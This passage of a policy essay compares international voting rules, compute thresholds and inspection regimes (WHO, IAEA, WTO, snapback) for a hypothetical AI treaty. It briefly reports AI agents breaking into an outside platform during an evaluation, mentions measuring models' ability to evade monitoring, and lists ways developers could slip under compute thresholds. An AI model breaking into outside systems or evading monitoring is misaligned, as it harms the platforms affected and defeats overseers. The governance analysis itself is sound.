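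### The amended Regulations and the states that refused them

The Health Assembly adopted a large set of amendments in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an outbreak must be of a communicable disease and require rapid international action involving whole governments. It must also have spread widely within several countries, overwhelmed health systems, and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The director-general again decides alone. Tedros found in May 2026, and again in August, that Ebola did not reach this level, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

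The new level does not solve the problem that divided the COVID-19 committee. The hesitant members wanted a level below an emergency, but states rejected a proposal for one, the "early action alert", and instead added a level at the top of the scale.

Amendments bind every party that does not reject them in time, and eleven states rejected these. Seven of them, including Germany, said they needed parliamentary approval first. After Palestine joined the Regulations in December 2025, WHO counted 184 of 197 parties under the new text, by then including Germany. Four other states had more time to decide because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadline. One of them, Slovakia, decided in March 2026 to reject the new text, citing possible conflicts with human rights and its constitution, according to TASR's *Slovak Government Backs Rejection of IHR Revision* (2026). New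 Zealand also rejected it. McLennan (2026) points out in *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* that the country's health and foreign ministers decided without cabinet approval and gave different reasons.

The American objection went furthest. The US health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the WHO would be able to "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". The amended Regulations give the WHO no such power. They still define its recommendations as non-binding and affirm each state's right to make its own health laws. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* also confirms that the recommendations remain advice.

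Trump had already started the one-year process of leaving the WHO when he returned to office in January 2025. In his order, he complained that the organization had mishandled COVID-19 and could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence. Six months later his administration rejected the amendments as a violation of American sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics*. A director-general would find it hard to satisfy both the complaint that the WHO gave in to governments too easily and the complaint that it could overrule them.

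A declaration may soon have greater consequences. The amendments already oblige the WHO to help states get medicines and vaccines once an emergency is declared. The Health Assembly adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025, under which the director-general's determinations would trigger legal duties for states, but members were still negotiating a central annex in July 2026, according to WHO (2026). States have tolerated a director-general who decides alone partly because a declaration triggers so little automatically. If the IAEA's trouble with the word "non-compliance" is any guide, governments will lobby harder over each declaration once it obliges them to act.

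## Fixed technical triggers or staff judgment

The WHO's director-general has to judge whether an outbreak is "extraordinary", whereas the treaty in the Norland example sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This threshold is a bright-line trigger, which is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a procedure or prohibition without anyone's judgment. States that write a number into a treaty do most of the judging themselves, before any case arises. If they write "dangerous model" instead, whoever applies the phrase must decide what it covers, and that will usually be the staff.

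Lawyers call a command like the 10^26 limit a rule and a command like "train no dangerous models" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the work each involves. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers must decide its content in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply because people must guess what an adjudicator will decide and the adjudicator must then decide it. Lawmakers write a rule only once, so rules suit cases that are frequent and similar. People are also more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

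Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can make fine distinctions, though critics often compare a crude rule with a subtle standard. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Fixed triggers have two advantages for frontier AI, even though the work of writing them seems hard to justify when few companies train such models and each generation differs from the last. A company needs to know whether the law applies before it commits months of computing, and governments that distrust each other can check a number more easily than an official's reasoning.

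### What staff review adds to a line

Suppose companies train 200 large models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 60 models, 15 dangerous and 45 harmless. It misses the other five dangerous ones.

Suppose staff then spend ten weeks reviewing each of the 60 models the threshold flagged. They clear 36 of the 45 harmless models but also clear one dangerous model by mistake, so false alarms fall to nine and misses rise to six. The review cannot find the dangerous models that the threshold missed, because staff examine only the flagged ones.

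In the final case, staff also spend a week on each of the 140 models below the line. They find three of the five dangerous ones and wrongly hold up seven harmless ones. We can compare the results by assuming that a missed dangerous model costs $100 million on average, a needless delay costs $2 million, and a week of staff time costs $10,000.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models held up | Staff-weeks | Total cost |
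|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 5 | 45 | 0 | $590 million |
| Line, then staff review of models above it | 6 | 9 | 600 | $624 million |
| The same, plus a staff search below the line | 3 | 16 | 740 | $339 million |

With these invented figures, a staff review that can only grant exemptions is worse than no staff review, though it would be better than none if a missed model cost less than $66 million. Most of the benefit here comes from the search below the line, even though companies will press for exemptions and treaty drafters may see granting them as the moderate option. The line is still useful, because a full ten-week review of all 200 models would take 2,000 staff-weeks.

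### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a technical threshold for about half a century. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, but the agreement does not say how much is significant. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* quotes the agency's definition of a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figures allow for losses in processing, so a bomb can contain less, as the Nagasaki bomb did with about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

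The significant quantity is a planning goal. Staff use it to work out how often to visit a plant and how many items to measure to have a good chance of noticing that 8 kilograms are missing. It is not an allowance, since a state that diverts even one kilogram breaks its agreement. The IAEA Board took up South Korea's undeclared experiments, which involved far smaller amounts. In the Norland example, by contrast, the compute threshold determines the legal duty to report, so a company that stays just below it does not have to report.

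For decades, inspectors also worked from safeguards criteria that listed what they had to do at each type of declared facility. The criteria made their work easy to check and made it hard to accuse them of favouritism. But the criteria tied inspection effort to the amount of material a country declared, so inspectors spent much of their time in Japan, Germany and Canada, which had large civilian nuclear industries. Iraq declared little and received few inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had been secretly enriching uranium by several methods. Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have built a weapon by the autumn of 1993.

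The checklist was only part of the reason inspectors missed Iraq's programme. According to Mayhew, the IAEA always had the authority to look for undeclared material, but in practice it concentrated on what states had declared. Inspectors with complete freedom of judgment would also have missed it if they had looked only at declared plants.

### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA eventually settled on the state-level concept, a name its staff have used since 2004. Under it, staff consider everything they know about a country's nuclear activities together, instead of checking each plant against a list. Bytchkov and Cooley, in *IAEA Safeguards System*, describe how this works for states with comprehensive agreements.

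A team of staff, the state evaluation group, first identifies every technically plausible path by which the state could acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. It then decides which steps on those paths most need watching, chooses inspection measures for them and draws up a yearly plan. The group compares the inspection results with the state's own reports, open sources and information volunteered by other governments. Each year the secretariat uses this evaluation to judge whether the state has met its obligations.

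This system still uses the 8- and 25-kilogram figures, but the staff judge how a state might reach them. They consider six factors: the type of agreement the state has and the agency's past conclusions about the state; its nuclear industry and technical capabilities; the competence of its national nuclear authority; which inspection methods are practical there; how well it cooperates; and the agency's experience of working there. Rating a state's cooperation is much more subjective than looking up its type of agreement.

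In 2012 the concept caused a dispute between the staff and some member states. Russia, the leading critic, objected that inspections would depend on officials' subjective judgments, and that third countries could use the intelligence they supplied to direct inspectors at their rivals. The General Conference asked for a report. When the director-general delivered one in 2013, several governments on the Board wanted more explanation.

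The staff then held six technical meetings with member states and in August 2014 produced a much longer paper, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In it they promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, that they would use uniform procedures for states with the same type of agreement, and that counting nuclear material would remain at the core of the work. They wanted to concentrate on objectives instead of carrying out inspections "mechanistically", because in five years the material under safeguards had grown by 14 percent and the agency had taken on 136 more facilities and other locations. The Board took note of the document that September, which let the work continue without a vote to approve the concept.

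These assurances addressed the legal complaint better than the one about subjectivity. By the end of 2019 the staff had written customized approaches for 132 states. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that these documents are internal, so even the state concerned cannot see them, and that nobody outside the secretariat has assessed how well they work. The results also depend on each group's opinion of how quickly a country could acquire a technology it lacks. Russia renewed its objections in 2025 and 2026.

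A ban on intelligence from other governments would go too far. Most of the agency's information comes from the inspected states and its own inspections, but a tip can help inspectors decide where to look. In North Korea, American satellite images pointed to a suspected nuclear waste store that the government had not declared. The agency could then ask to visit the site and check for itself. Secrecy about the method is harder to defend. An AI agency could show each state the reasons for its inspection plan, but not the dates, and have outside experts compare the plans for similar countries.

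### Why AI rules count computation

Most proposals for an AI trigger use training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the usual reasons: compute can be measured and detected, suppliers can deny it to a buyer, and a concentrated industry makes the chips. More compute also predictably improves a model's performance in the first stage of training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model can take only a few. Training is therefore much easier to detect than use of the finished model.

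A company can also calculate a training run's compute before starting it, but it cannot test the model's abilities until the model exists. Barnett argues that an advance check matters most in the worst cases, because a government can hardly prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

The trouble is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Estimates of the speed vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates in which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate, which is based partly on subjective weights for different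 levels of capability. The estimate that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023, tenfold every two years, is now near the bottom of the range.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that matches today's 10^26 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Epoch AI warns that these estimates rest on few data points and that companies may train models to do well on the benchmarks behind them. Some of the gains may also come from techniques that help more at larger scale. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, developers with little compute gain less than average, and the threshold goes out of date more slowly for them. But even a threefold efficiency gain each year is too fast for a threshold that only a treaty amendment can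 change.

Developers can also get around the threshold. They can distil a model by training a smaller one on its outputs. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the copy kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. They can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original run's compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once may need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, and reasoning models were behind it.

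In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards. A commenter there cautioned that "most" leaves room for the largest models to exceed the limit. Even so, Norland's treaty would have missed several of the year's leading models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

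Lowering the threshold makes it harder to enforce. At 40 percent utilization, Norland's 50,000 chips need 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. They could perform 10^24 in about 14 hours, and a company with 500 such chips could do it in 58 days. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller data centres, not just watch a few giant ones. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps improving, for example if a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

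### Measuring the model instead

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare models by pretraining loss and use it as a basis for shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Companies could agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data.

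The pace at which loss falls can also change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Loss would have taken four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the current level at the old pace, but less than eight months at the new one.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of using loss, but not as the sole basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. According to his figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker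 model first. A company could also adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And limiting only the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to how much AI contributes to building new models and how well people can monitor them.

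Tests of the finished model measure the danger more directly. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much it speeds up AI research. Test scores still depend on judgment, because someone has to choose the tasks, decide how long the model may work on them and judge whether the company got the model to perform at its best. Staff who control those choices can change whether a model crosses the threshold without changing the threshold itself. Public benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, so the agency would have to keep replacing its tests.

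Incidents are another possible trigger. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. McCandlish argues that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone left that incident outside regulation. A duty to report serious incidents would apply to models of any size and would not require forecasting what they can do. But it works only after something has gone wrong, and it usually relies on the company to report itself.

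Someone also has to decide what counts as serious. Under the WHO's decision chart, a state must always report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. The state assesses other events using questions such as whether they are unusual and whether they could spread abroad. An AI agency could likewise require a report whenever a model breaks into an outside computer system, and leave less obvious events to judgment.

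### Combining a line with judgment

A treaty can use a numerical threshold to open an inquiry and leave the outcome to staff. Ansari describes compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen that cannot govern a model after training, and this arrangement uses them only to pre-screen. If credible evidence showed that Norland's company had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the inquiry would start without a vote. Norland's allies could not block it, and the director-general could not put it off for months, as the WHO's did with Ebola in 2014. Norland would also find it hard to claim that the staff had singled it out. Staff would still need the power to open some inquiries below the threshold, but the treaty could require written reasons for those and let the council stop them.

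States could let staff adjust the threshold within limits to keep it current. For example, the treaty might let staff lower it by up to a factor of ten each year, but never below 10^24 without a council vote. This is the bounded mandate from the theory of delegation, and the limits must not be too tight. If staff may cut the threshold only threefold a year while the compute needed falls tenfold, the threshold will be about 11 times too high after two years. Companies would also need notice of changes, so that a run that starts out exempt does not become reportable halfway through.

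The number can also create a presumption that the company may rebut. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the records. If Norland's treaty had presumed a breach whenever the staff's estimate reached the limit, the company would have had a strong reason to immediately produce the meter readings that later cleared it.

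But a rebuttable presumption only helps companies whose models are above the line and should not be. In the example of the 200 models, the five dangerous ones below the line did most of the damage. Staff therefore also need the power to bring a smaller model under the rules, and the burden of proof should then be on staff.

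## Rules that let a decision stand unless the council overturns it

States can put the burden of acting on their own council, much as a rebuttable presumption puts it on a company. Under a reverse majority rule, a proposal or finding stands unless a specified majority votes it down. Under negative consensus, it stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Both rules are at the third level on the scale of delegation, but they leave the council with very different amounts of control.

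### Five states and one inspection

Suppose a council of five states has to settle how many weeks inspectors will spend in Norland. The states' preferred lengths, which political scientists call their ideal points, are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 weeks. Of any two lengths, each state prefers the one closer to its ideal point. The staff choose a length, and the council can replace it if enough members agree on the replacement.

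If three votes are enough to overturn a decision, only 5 weeks is stable. If the staff choose 6, the members at 1, 3 and 5 will all prefer 5, and if the staff choose 4, the members at 5, 7 and 9 will prefer 5 too.

If replacing a decision takes four votes, any stay from 3 to 7 weeks stands. At 7 weeks, three members want a shorter stay and one wants a longer one, so neither side has four votes. At 7.5 weeks, the member who prefers 7 weeks would join the three, giving them enough votes to shorten the stay.

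If all five members must agree to overturn a decision, anything from 1 to 9 weeks stands, because any change makes at least one member worse off. Staff who want 8 weeks therefore end up with 5 under the three-vote rule, can choose 7 without being overturned under the four-vote rule, and get 8 under unanimity.

What happens when the council doesn't act matters as much as the number of votes it needs to act. Suppose inspectors usually stay 3 weeks, the staff want 7, and the council needs four votes to act. If the council must approve a longer stay, the members who want 1 and 3 weeks will oppose any increase, and the inspectors will leave after 3 weeks. If the staff's choice stands unless four members agree on something else, the inspectors will stay for 7 weeks. The members, their preferences and the number of votes needed are the same in both cases.

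Many real rules let the council reject a decision but not rewrite it, which helps the staff further. If rejection would cut the stay to 1 week, the staff can choose 8 weeks even when three votes are enough to reject, because the member who wants 5 weeks would rather have a stay three weeks too long than one four weeks too short. A council that can amend gets 5 weeks under the same three-vote rule. Drafters may still prefer a yes-or-no vote on technical findings, so that delegates cannot rewrite the staff's estimates.

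### The Iran vote under other rules

In the model every state votes, but on real councils many abstain, and the voting rule determines which side abstentions help. When the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, 19 members voted in favour, 3 voted against and 11 abstained (UN Geneva, 2025). The other two of the 35 members did not vote. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The table applies other rules to the same votes. For the two reverse rules, it treats the finding as one made by the staff.

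| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast (the Board's rule) | 12 of 22 votes in favour | Passes |
| Majority of all members | 18 of 35 in favour | Passes with one vote to spare |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 of 35 in favour | Fails by five votes |
| Consensus | No objections | Fails, with three objections |
| Reverse two-thirds | Stands unless 24 of 35 vote against | Stands, with three against |
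| Negative consensus | Stands unless all agree to reject it | Stands, with 19 in favour |

If the finding had needed approval from two-thirds of all members, the 13 who took no side would have had the same effect as votes against it, and five of them would have had to vote yes for it to pass. Under a reverse two-thirds rule, the finding stands unless two-thirds vote to overturn it, so taking no side helps it survive. Even if all 13 had voted against it, the total of 16 votes would have been too few to overturn it.

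The later votes on Iran followed a similar pattern. Three members opposed each resolution, while support rose from 19 in November 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*) to 21 in June 2026 (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, three members voted against, eight abstained and one could not vote because it was behind on its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That leaves 23 in favour, one short of two-thirds of the full Board. In the Syrian case of 2011, abstainers mattered even under the Board's actual rule, because the finding passed by 17 to 6 and the 12 members who took no side could have defeated it by voting no.

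These recounts are only rough, because some governments would vote differently under a different rule. A government that wants to offend neither the United States nor Iran can abstain today without deciding anything. Under a reverse rule, its abstention would help to condemn Iran, and Iranian diplomats would tell it so, so some abstainers would probably vote against the finding instead. A reverse rule would also have had no staff verdict to protect in June 2025. The IAEA's staff have avoided declaring non-compliance since 2003, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted that month's resolution.

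### The rules in use

States have written such defaults into treaties and laws on trade, budgets, mining, chemical weapons and sanctions.

| What stands by default | Who can stop it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| WTO panel ruling | All members present, including the winner | 60 days |
| WTO appeal ruling | All members present, including the winner | 30 days |
| EU fine for an excessive deficit | A qualified majority of the other euro-area governments | 10 days |
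| Seabed mining plan that experts recommend | Two-thirds of the votes, with a majority in every chamber | Normally 60 days |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of the 41 members of the Executive Council | 12 hours |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Nine of 15 votes in the Security Council, with no veto | 30 days |

The WTO's rule is the strongest. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members had to adopt a panel's report by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Since 1995, the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* has required members to adopt a report unless they decide "by consensus not to adopt" it. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so the winning government can prevent a rejection by objecting to it. Members have never rejected a report this way. The same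 default applies to setting up a panel and to authorizing a winner to retaliate with trade measures. The rule protects the decisions of independent panelists, who are not WTO staff, although the secretariat proposes their names.

The EU adopted its rule in 2011, after governments had treated each other leniently for years. In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had recommended tougher steps against France and Germany for running excessive deficits, and finance ministers declined to take them. Under the new rule, a fine the Commission recommends for a euro-area country takes effect unless ministers reject it within ten days. The accused government has no vote, and rejection requires a qualified majority, which means at least 55 percent of the voting governments, representing 65 percent of their combined population.

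The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining in international waters, has a 36-state Council and a Legal and Technical Commission of experts. *1994 Agt on Part XI* (1994), the treaty text that sets its voting rules, requires the Council to approve a mining plan that the experts recommend unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers, reject it. The chambers are groups of states with a shared interest, and three of them, for large consumers of the minerals, large investors and large exporters, have only four seats each. If two of the four investors vote for a plan, their chamber has no majority against it, and the plan is approved even if the other 34 states vote to reject it. The rule is therefore much closer to negative consensus than "two-thirds" suggests.

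The Authority's default also protects only the experts' recommendations to approve a plan. If they recommend against one, the Council can still approve it under its ordinary voting rules. By 2025 the Authority had granted about 30 exploration contracts, and the Council had never turned down a plan the experts recommended. An AI treaty with the same rule would let a risky training run go ahead whenever the experts approved it and the council was divided. Drafters who worry more about missed dangers than about delays would want the default to protect the experts' refusals instead.

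A default also has to be clear about what happens when a deadline passes. The 1994 text gives the Council two years to finish its rules on commercial mining once a state asks for them. If it misses that deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the two years ended in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. Lawyers still disagree about whether the phrase obliges the Council to approve an application or only to consider it.

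Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. *Article IX* lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the director-general need give the accused state only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 council members, or 31 votes, even though neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats, nine of the other 39 members can keep the inspection going by not voting.

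The default changes once the inspectors return. Their report covers the facts and how well the state cooperated, and the Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so the accused state's friends can now protect it by abstaining. A deadlocked Council would let inspectors into Norland but give no verdict on what they found.

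The last rule in the table, known as snapback, reversed the effect of the veto. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in return. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new ones. Resolution 2231 therefore allowed any participant in the deal to notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, they came back, so a single permanent member could restore them by vetoing the resolution.

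France, Germany and Britain gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got 4 votes in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, the United Nations reported. Both texts fell five votes short of the nine needed, so nobody had to veto them. Under the ordinary procedure, the nine governments that opposed relief would have had just enough votes to impose sanctions, but Russia or China would have vetoed them. Here Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block sanctions, because they needed a resolution to pass.

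### Blocked appointments

The WTO's negative consensus rule applies to reports, but members still appoint judges by ordinary consensus. A losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. The judges serve four-year terms, so a single government can shut the court down by blocking all replacements as terms expire. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017. By December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a case. In September 2026 the United States blocked the start of a new selection for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

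Losing governments have regained their old veto because the appeals court has no judges. Members may not consider a panel's report for adoption until any appeal is complete, and no appeal can be completed without judges. In 2022, for example, a panel ruled for the EU against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and Indonesia appealed. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. Governments still bring cases. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes a request that members considered on 24 November 2026. The United States can delay the panel by one meeting at most, but if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing.

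American officials said they were responding to years of overreach by the court. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) accused it of repeatedly failing to apply the rules as members had written them. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* notes that other members shared some of these concerns. It also gives the court's defence that the treaties are often vague and that the court had few resources.

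Members could lawfully correct the judges by adopting a binding interpretation of the treaties with a three-quarters vote. According to *Arrested norm development*, they never did so, even when rulings were highly controversial. The United States could not reject a ruling without the winner's consent, and in practice it could not get the membership to overrule the court either. It could act alone on appointments. A weaker default, such as letting a two-thirds vote reject a report, might have given the United States another way to challenge rulings. But the United States might also have lost those votes and blocked the judges' appointments anyway.

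A simpler remedy is to give appointments a default too, as the WTO already does for panels. If the parties can't agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the director-general, who must choose them within 10 days. For the Appellate Body, the WTO's rules require only that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", with no default if members leave them empty. The Appellate Body no longer sits, though panels still do. An AI agency's review panel would be harder to shut down if its members stayed until their successors arrived, or if the agency's director-general filled any seat the council left empty for 60 days.

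The Iran sanctions had the same weakness. Their return also restored a panel of independent experts to monitor them. The Security Council appoints these experts by consensus, and for a year it could not agree on any, although Guterres had proposed names (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, with 11 members in favour and 2 abstaining, so the panel ended without ever having a member. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that a Russian veto had ended expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

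### Decisions that nobody proposes

A reverse majority can protect a decision only after someone has made it. In July 2016 the EU's finance ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. This exposed each country to a fine of up to 0.2 percent of its annual output, about €2 billion for Spain. Ministers could have blocked the fines only by a qualified majority, but the Commission recommended a fine of zero for both countries, citing their difficult economic circumstances and promises of reform. The ministers accepted this in August.

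The stronger default may have made the Commission more cautious. In 2003 it could recommend action against France and Germany knowing that ministers would either share responsibility or take the blame for refusing. In 2016 it would have been almost solely responsible for a fine. The two decisions came from different Commissions in very different economic conditions, so they are weak evidence. Still, an AI secretariat could feel the same pressure if its accusation against a major government were almost certain to stand.

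States have been even more reluctant to use challenge inspections. No government has requested one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of breaking it. A request is an open accusation, and the accuser must supply the information behind it, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim it has been cleared. The Council can also decide that the request was an abuse and consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

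*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the Douma attack in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian targets. Under the treaty, the request had a good chance of succeeding, since Syria's supporters would have needed 31 votes to block it. But the inspectors would have entered a country at war whose government controlled the roads, and the treaty allows the inspected state to protect sensitive installations unrelated to chemical weapons. The 12-hour deadline and the high threshold made it hard for the Council to stop an inspection, but they gave governments no reason to request one. An AI treaty could let staff or a fixed trigger open the inquiry, so that no government would have to accuse Norland first.

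Snapback raised a different problem, because states disagreed about who was entitled to start it. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in 2020. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. Most of the Security Council disagreed, and the sanctions were not restored. In 2025 Russia also disputed the Europeans' right to start snapback, and Britain replied that this required only a notification from a participant. When a default leaves opponents no way to win the final vote, they have good reason to argue that the procedure was never validly started.

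A government that can start and stop the countdown can also use it in bargaining. Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions would have stayed off if the government that gave notice had reported within 30 days that the problem was solved. The British representative said that her country had offered Iran more time if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran did not accept the offer. The offer was credible because the Europeans did not need another vote to bring the sanctions back.

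### Decisions that members do not accept

The return of the Iran sanctions also shows that a default can do little about governments that refuse to recognize the result. UN staff consider the sanctions to have been in force since 27 September 2025, but Russia and China deny that snapback happened, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether it could hold a meeting about the sanctions committee. The vote passed 11 to 2, because vetoes do not apply to procedural questions. The American representative complained that two members were blocking delivery of the committee's regular report. Liberia proposed that UN staff do the reporting for the time being.

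Sanctions need many governments to enforce them, and Iran's main partners are among those that refuse. The WTO has a remedy that doesn't require the losing government's allies to do anything. If a government ignores a ruling that members have adopted, the winner can ask to withdraw trade benefits of equal value, and members must authorize this unless they reject the request by consensus. The winner then raises its own tariffs. This favours countries with large markets, since a small country's tariffs may barely affect a large one.

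In the Norland case, a halt in chip sales would work in a similar way if the main exporter accepted the staff's finding. If the exporter rejected it, Norland could keep buying chips, no matter how many votes the council would have needed to overturn the finding. Such a refusal becomes more likely as findings become harder to overturn. Under negative consensus, a finding can stand with the support of one government out of a hundred, and the other 99 may see no reason to enforce it.

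## Scientific panels and the approval of their reports by governments

States sometimes ask a panel of experts to settle the facts before anyone has to act on them, so that governments will find it harder to reject the findings later. Most of the experts keep their jobs at universities, institutes or companies, and they serve as neither permanent staff nor delegates. Some panels, such as the WHO's emergency committees and the scientific panel under the EU's AI law, advise an official or a regulator. Others report to governments, which can approve a report, accept it, note it or merely receive it.

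| What governments do | Effect on the text | Effect on its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Delegates agree on every line and can change or delete any of them | Every government has consented to the wording |
| Accept | Delegates take the text as a whole, without discussing its lines | Governments vouch for the report's balance but not for any one sentence |
| Note | None | Governments acknowledge the report and take no position on it |
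| Receive | None | The report is as credible as its authors |

The first two definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. According to the IPCC (2024), governments that accept a text signify that it gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject. The UN General Assembly stated in 2001 that "takes note of" means neither approval nor disapproval. Noting can still matter in practice, since the IAEA's staff went ahead with their state-level concept after the Board had only taken note of it.

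### How the IPCC approves a summary

An IPCC report has long technical chapters and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Ministers, journalists and negotiators mostly read the summary, so governments approve it line by line but only accept the chapters. IPBES, the equivalent panel for biodiversity, divides its reports in the same way. An IPCC report goes through six steps under the panel's procedures (IPCC, 2013).

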